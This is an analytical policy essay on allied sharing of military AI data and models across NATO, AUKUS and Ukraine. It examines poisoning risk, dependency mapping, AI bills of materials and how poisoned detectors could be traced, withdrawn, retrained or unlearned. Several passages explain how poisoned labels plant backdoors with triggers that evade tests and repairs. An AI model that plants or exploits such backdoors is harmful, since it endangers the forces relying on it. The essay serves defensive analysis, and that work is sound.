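A member with a 2% risk may not spend money to lower it, for a reason the economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal explained in *Interdependent Security* (2003). In their main example, an airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose an aircraft to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't, so its spending buys less safety than it would if the other airlines screened bags too.

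The same reasoning applies to an alliance in which a breach anywhere costs every member €1 billion and a second breach does no further damage. An unprotected member has a 2% chance of causing a breach, and it can remove that chance for €15 million a year.

If all the others are protected, a member that pays avoids an expected loss of 2% of €1 billion, or €20 million. Paying makes sense. If none of the 31 others is protected, its payment matters only in the years when none of them lets the attacker in:

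$$0.02\times0.98^{31}\times €1\text{ billion}\approx €10.7\text{ million}$$

Now paying €15 million doesn't make sense for any member, so each saves the money and faces an expected loss of €476 million. Nobody has been foolish or dishonest, since each member's own protection would make little difference while the rest stay exposed.

The way out is to get enough members to protect themselves first, which Kunreuther and Heal call tipping. With these numbers, once 17 of the 32 members are protected, each remaining member saves about €15.1 million by protecting itself too, slightly more than the protection costs. An alliance could subsidise the first 17 or make protection a condition of entry, and the other 15 would then have a financial reason to follow.

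The assumption that a second breach does no further damage is more realistic for a destroyed aircraft than for a stolen dataset. If every breach does separate damage, a member that pays for protection saves €20 million whatever the others do. The other 31 members, who pay nothing towards it, save €620 million between them. If protection cost €25 million, no member would buy it for its own benefit alone, even though each purchase would be worth €640 million to the alliance. When one member improves its defences, however, some of the attacks it would have suffered may fall on its allies instead. The model leaves this out, so the €620 million is probably too high.

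Either way, alliances can't rely on each member's self-interest to produce enough security. They need entry rules, inspections or shared funding. Three current programmes give some idea of how far governments have got with these.

| | NATO's data-sharing ecosystem | AUKUS trials | Ukraine's Avengers Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What partners share | Data and, by design, AI models | AI models, retraining and algorithms | The chance to train on combat data |
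| Who can add | Allies, NATO bodies, industry and researchers | Teams from the three countries | Ukrainian forces |
| Who can take | Users whose requests the owner's rules allow | The other two countries | Partners take models but no data |
| Public safeguards | Identity checks, classification levels and owners' rules | Very few details | Vetting, contracts, a ban on copying, export permits and annual audits |

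### NATO: data under the owner's rules

NATO (2024) launched the Alliance Data Sharing Ecosystem cautiously, with a pilot on public and unclassified data in four areas, including maritime surveillance and the security of undersea infrastructure. In February 2025 the alliance's governing council approved a data strategy that aims to have the ecosystem working by 2030. Under the strategy, NATO protects data at its source, and the ally that supplied it sets the rules for its use. Users would find data through a "catalogue of catalogues". The ecosystem is also meant to give access to AI models, so backdoors are a concern as well as leaks.

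*Maritime Resource Enablers*, from NATO's maritime research centre (CMRE), describes a prototype in which producers publish each data product with its classification level, and consumers find it and ask for access. More than 150 people used the system to share hundreds of products during two exercises off Portugal in September 2025. The exercises showed that governed sharing can work at speed among many countries. They provide little evidence about security, because CMRE reports how many people used the system but not how it coped with a hostile participant.

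NATO wants allies, its own bodies, industry and research partners to share data and label it together. Joint labelling would help countries that can't afford to do the work alone, but it could also let a compromised participant put false labels on someone else's images unless the owner checks the labels. NATO's strategy says that users should be able to assess the integrity of data, but doesn't specify how.

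The rules that data owners set restrain honest partners more than they restrain intruders. If Norway lets Italy fetch sonar recordings on condition that Italy doesn't pass them on, Italian officials will probably comply, but someone who has broken into the Italian network will not.

The design isn't settled either. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Digital Transformation* (2025) describes the ecosystem as a federation of data lakes with common identity management, while the data strategy refers to federated data meshes. Goffus wants NATO to combine its members' sensor data in a new central cloud, and has said that it must not be a "federated system of systems", because many of those are proprietary and communicate badly. These plans could fit together if they cover different kinds of data, but they would expose members in different ways. Allied Command Transformation planned the first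 classified pilots for late 2025 and full development by 2028. NATO's communications agency, NCIA (2026), reported that experts presented the ecosystem at a NATO event in Istanbul in May 2026. The think tank CEPA complains of a "say/do gap" in NATO's digital plans.

The 48% figure is a warning about a mature ecosystem, not today's. A breach of unclassified maritime data would hardly matter to all 32 members. The risk will rise as NATO adds classified data and models, and the alliance could set entry standards before then.

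### AUKUS: models exchanged in flight

AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, has only three members but takes a greater risk by sharing AI models. In a joint trial in England in April 2023, the three countries' AI-enabled drones and ground vehicles found and tracked military targets as one swarm. The British defence ministry said the next month that the teams had retrained models while the drones were in flight and exchanged models between countries.

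Later work covered more systems. In a trial in Australia called TORVICE, the partners exposed robotic vehicles to electronic interference. In December 2023 the three defence ministers described common algorithms for P-8A maritime patrol aircraft to process recordings from all three countries' sonobuoys, which are floating sensors that detect submarines by sound.

The military benefit of sharing is speed. If an enemy repaints its vehicles overnight, the first of three partners to film them can retrain the detector and give it to the other two the same day. But an attacker can also exploit that speed, because corrupted retraining data from one partner could affect all three armed forces before anyone had properly checked the new model.

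AUKUS has one advantage over a catalogue of data, because partners that receive a model's weights can run their own tests before using the model, if they take the time. The public announcements do not explain whether the partners do this, who may approve a retrained model, or how they would withdraw a bad one. TORVICE was a test of outside interference, which is a different problem from a poisoned model supplied by a partner.

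If each of three members has a 2% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance that at least one is breached is about 6%. More than three organisations are involved, which raises the risk. Since September 2024, an exemption in US arms-export rules has let approved companies in Australia, the UK and the US exchange many controlled goods and much technical data without a separate licence. This considerably reduces commercial and administrative costs, but it also means the security of a shared model may depend on a subcontractor that its own government doesn't know about.

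### Ukraine: models may leave, but the data stays

Ukraine has kept its two platforms separate. Brave1 Dataroom opened in January 2026 to Ukrainian companies only, mainly because the data is so sensitive, according to *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026). The other platform, Avengers Labs, admits foreigners under a government resolution of 12 March 2026.

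The law firm Asters summarises the resolution in *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*. Foreign defence bodies can join through a treaty or an access agreement. The resolution excludes the aggressor state, countries under certain EU arms restrictions, and countries with serious weaknesses in their money-laundering controls. Companies undergo a review of up to 30 days, then sign a contract that covers where and for how long they may use the platform, how the ministry will monitor them, and whether they may use subcontractors. Nobody may extract or copy the underlying data, and the ministry needs a state permit to export military products from the project.

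Partners have little opportunity to poison the dataset because, according to public accounts, they have no role in supplying it. Deputy defence minister Yuriy Myronenko told Defense News that "the data is brought in directly by the people who are fighting", and the ministry then centralises it. Myronenko also said that the platform follows American government security standards and that one of the Big Four accounting firms audits it every year. Most military datasets seem to get less outside scrutiny, but an audit of passwords and permissions can still miss false labels in the data.

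If only Ukraine can add data, the chance of poisoning is the same with a hundred partners as with three. The partners are largely protected from one another, but they all depend on data from one ministry and one front line. One pilot project in the British agreement, for example, uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that detect intruders, and the UK government announced in August that it was about to install the technology at a defence site in Britain. A fault in the Ukrainian data could, in principle, leave a gap in that site's defences.

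Ukraine's exposure grows with each partner, because each one leaves with a trained model that a spy could steal and use as a copy model against Ukrainian detectors. If thirty partners each had an independent 2% risk of theft per year, Russia would have a 45% chance each year of getting at least one model. The ban on copying protects the footage but does not prevent the theft of trained models.

*Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes the ban on taking the videos away as a source of bargaining power. Partners that have to come back for fresh data have a reason to maintain the relationship, while they might lose interest in Ukraine if they could keep the videos. Kyiv can also change or withdraw permission at any time. This control helps with security too, since Ukraine can cut off a partner that has suffered a breach, although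 it can't recall the models that the partner has already trained.

Steckler and Winter-Levy see limits to this power. Battlefield data loses value as the war changes, synthetic data is improving, and partners may invest in alternatives if Kyiv restricts access too tightly. A restriction that protects Ukraine's data from theft may therefore also persuade an ally to build its own dataset.

### Battlefield data as a club good

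Economists call something a club good if many people can use it without using it up, but its managers can keep others out. An uncrowded private swimming pool is close to one. Kot and colleagues argue that battlefield data is an artificial club good. Governments have to restrict access to it because it loses much of its strategic value if the enemy gets it. Without those restrictions, it would be similar to a public good, like a lighthouse, because data doesn't wear out when another company trains on it and almost anyone on a battlefield can record some.

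Kot and colleagues want defence ministries to manage the club. A ministry would decide who may join, maintain the quality of the data and offer it to all relevant contractors on equal terms. It would also require companies to test AI systems on this data before the armed forces adopt them. Start-ups would gain most, because established contractors already have data from their own equipment.

Their main technical argument is that wider use of battlefield data makes models more robust. Commercial data comes from fairly orderly conditions, whereas a drone's flight log from a war zone records what happened when the enemy jammed its radio link. A developer with many such logs can build a drone that copes better with jamming. This is plausible, and the large demand for Ukrainian data suggests developers believe it.

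Kot and colleagues are less convincing when they extend their robustness argument to deliberate manipulation. Varied data helps a model handle conditions like those in the data, but adding clean data did little to stop backdoors in the experiments on language models. The compulsory test could even give false reassurance. If the ministry draws training and test data from the same corrupted collection, mislabelled drones will appear in both, and a model that has learned the false labels will score well.

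Economic theory says that a club, such as one that shares a swimming pool, should stop admitting people when the crowding caused by the next member would outweigh the benefit to the others. Shared data doesn't get crowded, but each new member adds to the risk of a breach, which is also a reason to limit membership. A ministry that manages a data-sharing club should weigh that risk against the benefit of admitting each new member, and it should keep some of the test data away from everyone who contributes to training.

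### What restriction costs

Not sharing data puts armed forces at disadvantages that rarely appear in a security assessment, including weaker models. If one of five equal partners withdraws from the pool, its error from limited data more than doubles under the square-root rule. The partner may also lose all examples of a weapon that only its allies have encountered.

Partners that don't share data also duplicate work. Five air forces that each collect and label data on the same type of drone spend roughly five times as much as one, and they compete for the few labellers who have security clearances. Even the United States lacks usable data. Its warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, but Steckler and Winter-Levy quote a navy technology chief as saying the fleet captures "minuscule percentages" of it.

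Incompatible systems may be the greatest danger, because a drone that one ally has seen and another has not is a much more immediate threat than a hypothetical backdoor. According to Inside Defense's *NATO official* (2025), Goffus believes that NATO's members already have enough sensors to track many of the drones and missiles that threaten Europe, but their systems can't exchange the data in real time. The problem exists within single countries too. Kot and colleagues report that the US Air Force's F-35 and the US Army's ground systems need intermediary equipment to share information, and that people still carry classified data by hand between unconnected networks.

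Chatham House argues that European countries cannot quickly replace American cloud services and weapons software, and that NATO's common systems may fragment if each country follows its own data strategy. It concludes that sharing across the whole of NATO is currently the only workable way to protect both the members' sovereignty and their security. This is a strong argument for common standards but a weaker one for sharing any particular data, since allies can agree on formats without giving one another all the data that fits them.

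In *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, a brief for Georgetown University's CSET, Stanley-Lockman (2021) warns that coalitions may field AI systems that some partners can't use because the systems were built on different legal and policy assumptions. The brief recommends more cooperation on testing, which is a less risky way to start sharing. The United States already has agreements with at least 11 countries that let the parties use each other's test sites for a fee, so they needn't pool money or build anything new. A successful test in an unfamiliar place also gives allies better evidence that a model is reliable than another test at home.

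Shared testing can also make poisoning harder to hide, a benefit Stanley-Lockman doesn't discuss. Suppose Australia tests a British detector on images that Britain has never seen and that played no part in training. An attacker who has poisoned the British data would also have to corrupt the Australian test to hide a general fault or a weakness against one type of drone. The test would still miss a backdoor with an unusual trigger. But Australia would reveal little by running it, because it can keep its images and send back only the scores.

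### Should sharing be the default?

NATO has decided that sharing data "shall become the norm", while Comiter argues in the Belfer Center study that critical data should not be shared by default. The two positions are closer than they sound, because NATO also leaves owners in control of their data and Comiter doesn't rule out all sharing. But the default determines what happens to the thousands of datasets that nobody has time to consider one by one. Officials would have to justify withholding a dataset if sharing were the norm, and releasing it under Comiter's rule.

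The rule fits Comiter's case against shared datasets, since each new user, however honest and careful, increases the damage one compromise can do. The officials who approve a release seldom take this into account, because the damage would mostly affect other people's systems. Kunreuther and Heal found the same gap between private and shared losses in security spending.

The rule would work badly if officials applied it to everything. Kot and colleagues report that the American security services have long seen excessive classification as a serious obstacle to sharing, and an official who refuses a request takes much less personal risk than one who approves it. "Critical" therefore needs a narrow definition. A dataset could reasonably count as critical if several important systems would fail together were the data false, or if an enemy could use it to defeat systems already in service. Footage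 of Shaheds that trains dozens of interceptors would qualify, but most weather records would not.

Erik Lin-Greenberg argues in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that AI can strain an alliance even if the data is sound. Members guard sensitive information, store data in incompatible forms and have very unequal resources, which makes joint operations harder. AI may also speed up a crisis while allied governments are still trying to reach agreement, and rivals can use it to spread false information that divides them. Lin-Greenberg suggests that allies prepare for these problems with common standards and training rather than give up on AI.

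Most of these strains are political, and some are arguments for more sharing. Two allies whose models learned from different data may get opposite answers about whether an approaching aircraft is hostile, and they would then have only minutes to resolve the disagreement. Training on the same data would make such disagreements rarer, but it would also make both models more likely to be wrong in the same way, in which case no disagreement would alert the allies to the error.

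An enemy could use poisoning to divide an alliance. If investigators found false labels in one member's data, the others might stop trusting everything it had supplied, even though most of it was correct. A convincing rumour of poisoning, spread by an enemy, might have the same effect. Allies would be much better placed to handle such a claim if they had agreed in advance how to investigate it.

The default can differ between kinds of access. Ukraine applies Comiter's rule to the footage itself, which no partner may take, and something closer to NATO's norm to training on it. This protects the footage well against theft, but it doesn't limit how many systems depend on the same frames, which was Comiter's other concern. That number rises with every partner that signs.

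## Tracing and withdrawing poisoned data and models

Suppose an analyst at a shared image store finds 250 pictures of hostile aircraft that all have the same wing marking and the false label "friendly". Dozens of partners have already trained on the store. Its managers now have five jobs:

1. Freeze the dataset so that nobody else trains on it.
2. Find the models that learned from it and the systems that run those models.
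3. Warn the people who hold them.
4. Move the work to another system, or to people.
5. Repair or retrain the models.

A crew about to launch an interceptor needs a warning long before anyone has finished tracing the poisoned data, so the two jobs overlap. In the Belfer Center study, Comiter therefore wanted operators to write a response plan in advance and start it as soon as they learn of an intrusion.

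A freeze is harmful in wartime because it also cuts developers off from new, good footage. If the store has kept a code for each source and all the false labels came from one contractor, the managers can freeze that contractor's deliveries and leave the rest open. They should keep the bad pictures, because investigators need them to work out what the trigger is and later to test whether a repair has worked.

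NSA, CISA and partner agencies advise engineers who permanently change an item, for instance by cropping a picture, to save the result as a new entry and document the change. A data store that does this can reconstruct what a developer downloaded months earlier. But the agencies also accept that owners may need to delete older material that is no longer relevant, and investigators may want that material after a poisoning.

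### Maps of shared dependencies

In the Belfer Center study, Comiter proposed "rapid shared vulnerability mapping" to find affected systems quickly. Each organisation would record which datasets, models and tools its AI systems have in common. The map has to exist before an attack so that administrators who learn of a bad dataset know at once which other systems are at risk. Comiter wanted policymakers to make such maps compulsory.

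When a dataset has gone to a hundred companies, somebody has to join together the maps of each company's systems. This works only if everyone uses the same name for the same dataset. The joined map would also show an enemy which dataset is most worth poisoning, so it needs as much protection as the data.

### What AI bills of materials record

Comiter's idea now takes the form of the AI bill of materials, the inventory of components that the House committees recommended for Chinese models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) quotes a 2023 statement by the US cyber agency CISA that AI models and the data they depend on belong in software bills of materials. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) outlined a version for AI. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) followed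 in May with a list of 50 minimum elements, which covers some of the investigators' questions better than others.

| What investigators need to know | What the G7 list provides |
|---|---|
| Exactly which dataset it was | A name, an identifier and a hash |
| Who collected and labelled it | The contributing organisations, collection methods and labelling steps |
| Which model this one came from | The model's lineage |
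| Which models came from this one | Derivatives, if the developer knows of them |
| Which models a system contains | A list of components |
| Which systems run a given model | Nothing |
| Whom to warn | Nothing |

The gaps all arise because a bill of materials lists the ingredients of a product, while someone with a poisoned ingredient needs to find every product that contains it. One office could do that if it held everybody's bills, but the G7 list doesn't create such an office. A buyer can use the contact details to report a flaw to the producer, but the producer can't use them to reach the buyer.

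The dataset hash is also of limited use, because companies usually clean data before training and removing a single picture changes the hash. A search for the poisoned dataset's hash would find only the companies that used the dataset unchanged. The list has an entry for datasets that derive largely from another, which would help if people filled it in, but the whole list is voluntary. Authors may also enter "unknown" for a model's hash or version if they don't have it. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group itself warns that a bill of materials does little for security unless organisations connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

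American law may oblige defence contractors to do some of this. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a security policy for its AI systems. The next section orders a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon buys, which the department must then write into its contract rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). Bynum's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposes adding an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials" to those rules. A contract rule could at least give one large buyer the bills of materials, which it could then search.

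### Twenty-four systems

A small example shows how quickly gaps in the records add up. One poisoned dataset trains four models. Customers fine-tune each model three times, which makes 12 versions, and install each version in two systems, so the poison may have reached 24 systems. To trace any one of them, investigators need records of three handovers: from dataset to model, from model to version, and from version to system. If each record is there and correct with a probability of 90%, the average number they can trace is

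$$24 \times 0.9^3 \approx 17.5$$

and six or seven systems stay in service with nobody aware of the problem.

The average hides a worse possibility, because the systems share records. A missing record at the last handover hides one system, but a missing record at the first hides six. If records go missing independently, there is a 34% chance that at least one of the first four is gone. To find all 24 systems, investigators need all 40 records, and the chance of that is

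$$0.9^{40} \approx 1.5\%$$

With records that are 99% reliable, the average rises to 23.3 systems and the chance of finding all of them to 67%.

The gain per record also depends on the handover. If the four records at the first handover were perfect, investigators would trace 19.4 systems on average. Perfecting all 24 records at the last handover would give the same average. A force with little money for record-keeping should therefore start with the people who download the dataset.

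Investigators can also find affected models by testing them. Once the wing marking is known, anyone who holds a detector can check how it responds to marked aircraft, even without records, but they have to know that they should run the test. The test can clear systems too, since some developers may have removed the poisoned pictures while cleaning their data.

### Does a central store keep better records?

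A central store has an advantage at the first handover because every download goes through one administration. If that makes the first four records 99% reliable while the others stay at 90%, the average number of systems traced rises only from 17.5 to 19.2, because the other two handovers happen elsewhere. Ukraine's Avengers Labs should do better than an ordinary store because its partners train on the platform, so the ministry can record every model that leaves. If partners also fine-tuned there, and the ministry recorded the first two handovers with 99% reliability, the average would be 21.2.

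In a federated catalogue each owner keeps its own logs. Hershkovitz warns that tracking provenance through large distributed pipelines produces huge amounts of metadata and requires specialised infrastructure. Owners may also record the same user under different names or delete their logs after different periods. But an owner that looks after its own data is more likely to know which unit filmed it and which firm labelled it. Compared with a central store, distributed sharing may therefore keep better records of where data came from but worse records of where it went. Nobody seems to have measured this, and Advana's missing agreements show that centralising data doesn't by itself ensure good records.

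In federated learning, the server's operator knows exactly which partners received the shared model. But if the system uses secure aggregation, which hides individual partners' updates, the operator can't tell whose update damaged the model.

Partners could combine the two by leaving the data with its owners and keeping one joint register of who fetched what. The register would become a target, because an intruder who deleted an entry could hide an affected system from the search. A signed ledger that nobody can delete from, which the agencies recommend for data, would suit the register too.

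### Warnings that never arrive

Even with a complete map, a warning may not get through. Hershkovitz writes that defence and intelligence agencies frequently fine-tune public models, which then become part of classified work. The developer of such a model doesn't know whom to warn, because the agency has no reason to reveal that it uses the model. Within a single government, the managers of an unclassified store may not have the clearance to know that a secret programme took their data.

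One way round this is to publish the warning. The store's managers announce the identifier and hash of the bad dataset, and each secret programme checks its own records without telling anyone. One element of the G7 list is a link to databases of known vulnerabilities, which would be a suitable place for such notices. Somebody still has to carry the notice onto networks that have no connection to the internet. The enemy can also read it, and may use the backdoor before the repairs are ready.

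A foreign buyer of a sealed interceptor drone doesn't know which datasets went into it, so a public notice is of little help and the buyer depends on the manufacturer for a warning. The manufacturer may need its government's permission first, since a warning about a classified dataset itself releases information that disclosure officers may have to approve. If the first buyer has since passed the drones to another country, the warning may also go to the wrong ministry.

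In June 2026, a House subcommittee proposed a programme for reporting, tracking and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the Pentagon, with protection for people who disclose them. According to *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, most other details were still vague. The programme would cover incidents within the department, so a foreign air force using the same detector would need another channel.

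### How long a removal takes

There seems to be no public case of an armed force withdrawing a model because of poisoning. The best evidence of how quickly a force could withdraw one comes from the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's Claude models in 2026, which followed a dispute over terms of use and involved no known poisoning.

Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and five days later Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude a supply-chain risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the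 exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions (Fortune, 2026).

The courts have disagreed about the designation, which the Pentagon made under two different laws. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that in August a federal judge in California called it "unlawful retaliation". In September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the other case. The majority took seriously the argument that an overly constrained model might shut down in the middle of an operation, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably rehear the case.

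The removal went ahead in the meantime. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products out within 180 days, by 2 September. Eleven days later, the department's AI chief said it would take more than a month just to start replacing those used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 10 September Under Secretary Emil Michael estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved. Michael said the work on Maven had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month. In October Palantir's technology chief said the replacement was complete and had not affected operations, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s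 AI* (Stan, 2026). Palantir supplies Maven and has an interest in saying so, but its account agrees fairly well with Michael's. The removal took between six and seven months.

In most ways this was an easy case. Everybody knew which product to remove, senior leaders gave the order, and nobody had to trace which models had been trained on which data. Language models also usually run on servers, where engineers can replace one for many users at once, whereas a detector may sit on thousands of drones. And because nobody thought Claude had a backdoor, users could keep working with it until the replacement was ready. With a poisoned detector, commanders would have to either switch it off that day or keep relying on it for months.

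### Falling back on another system

The choice is easier if a second system is ready. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that, whatever one thought of the dispute, the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model. It has since moved to several suppliers. But having two suppliers is not enough to protect against poisoning if both detectors were trained on the same Ukrainian footage, because both may have the same backdoor. A dependency map would let a force check for shared training data when it buys the second system.

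People also need practice with the replacement model. Scientific American quotes Kahn, a researcher who studies the tendency to trust machines too much. Kahn worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones.

The last resort is to have people do the work. Comiter's Belfer Center study gives the example of the video of the 2019 New Zealand shooting. Facebook's algorithms automatically removed 1.2 million of 1.5 million known uploads, and the company had to use other techniques for the remaining 300,000. An intelligence unit might cope similarly by having analysts look through video again, but an air-defence crew with seconds to decide probably could not.

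### Restoring and retraining

The quickest repair is to reinstall a model from before the poisoning. This requires a saved copy and a reliable date for when the poisoning began. If the first false labels arrived in March, a model from February is unaffected by them, but it was not trained on drones that have appeared since. The date may be hard to establish because investigators may know only when they found the first bad picture, not when the first one arrived.

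Hershkovitz considers full retraining on verified clean data the most reliable remedy. For the 24 systems, that means retraining four models, repeating 12 rounds of fine-tuning and running 24 acceptance tests, which must be done in that order. Every company that fine-tuned a model must also still have its own images.

Schoepf and Foster (2024) note in *Potion* that retraining fails when some of the poisoned data remains unidentified, because that data puts the backdoor into the new model as well. If an attacker planted 1,000 poisoned pictures and investigators found 700, the remaining 300 would still exceed the 250 documents that were enough to create a backdoor in the experiments on language models.

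If the pooled data still has its source labels, engineers can avoid this search by discarding everything from the source of the poisoned data. In the pool of five air forces, they would lose 200,000 pictures to remove 250 bad ones. Under the square-root rule, the error from limited data would rise by about 12%. That seems acceptable unless the air force whose pictures were discarded was the only one to film a new drone.

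### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular examples from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Researchers developed it largely for privacy, where a person asks a company to delete their data and the company knows exactly which data to remove. After a poisoning attack, defenders often know only some of the poisoned data.

An exact form of unlearning retrains only the parts of a system that were trained on the bad data. This suits the voting ensembles described earlier, since 250 bad pictures can have reached at most 250 of 1,000 separate models and the other 750 do not need retraining. Approximate forms adjust the parameters of a single model to cancel the influence of the bad examples, which takes much less computation but does not guarantee that the influence is gone.

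Pawelczyk and colleagues reported in 2024 that unlearning failed to remove poison. *Delta-Influence* (2024) cites their work for the difficulties that arise when defenders don't know all the manipulated data. Schoepf and Foster's method for that situation starts from only a subset of the poison. It removed poison better than the earlier method it was based on, with an average accuracy loss of 1.41% instead of 5.68%.

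Later results were still mixed. *MUBox* (2025) tested several unlearning methods against false labels and backdoors, assuming in the defenders' favour that they had already identified the poisoned data. The results varied considerably with the type of attack and its settings. One method preserved the model's accuracy when unlearning 2,500 false labels but not 5,000. In April 2026, Hershkovitz judged that current methods often fail to remove hidden effects completely, especially in large models. Unlearning is therefore most useful for keeping a system running while engineers retrain its replacement.

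An attacker can also make unlearning harder. *Hard to Forget*, a 2021 study, describes poisoned data that slows the process, so defenders who count on a quick repair may have to wait.

Engineers can test any repair with the wing marking if somebody kept the poisoned pictures. But the repaired detector could pass that test and still have a backdoor if the attacker also planted a second marking that nobody has found.
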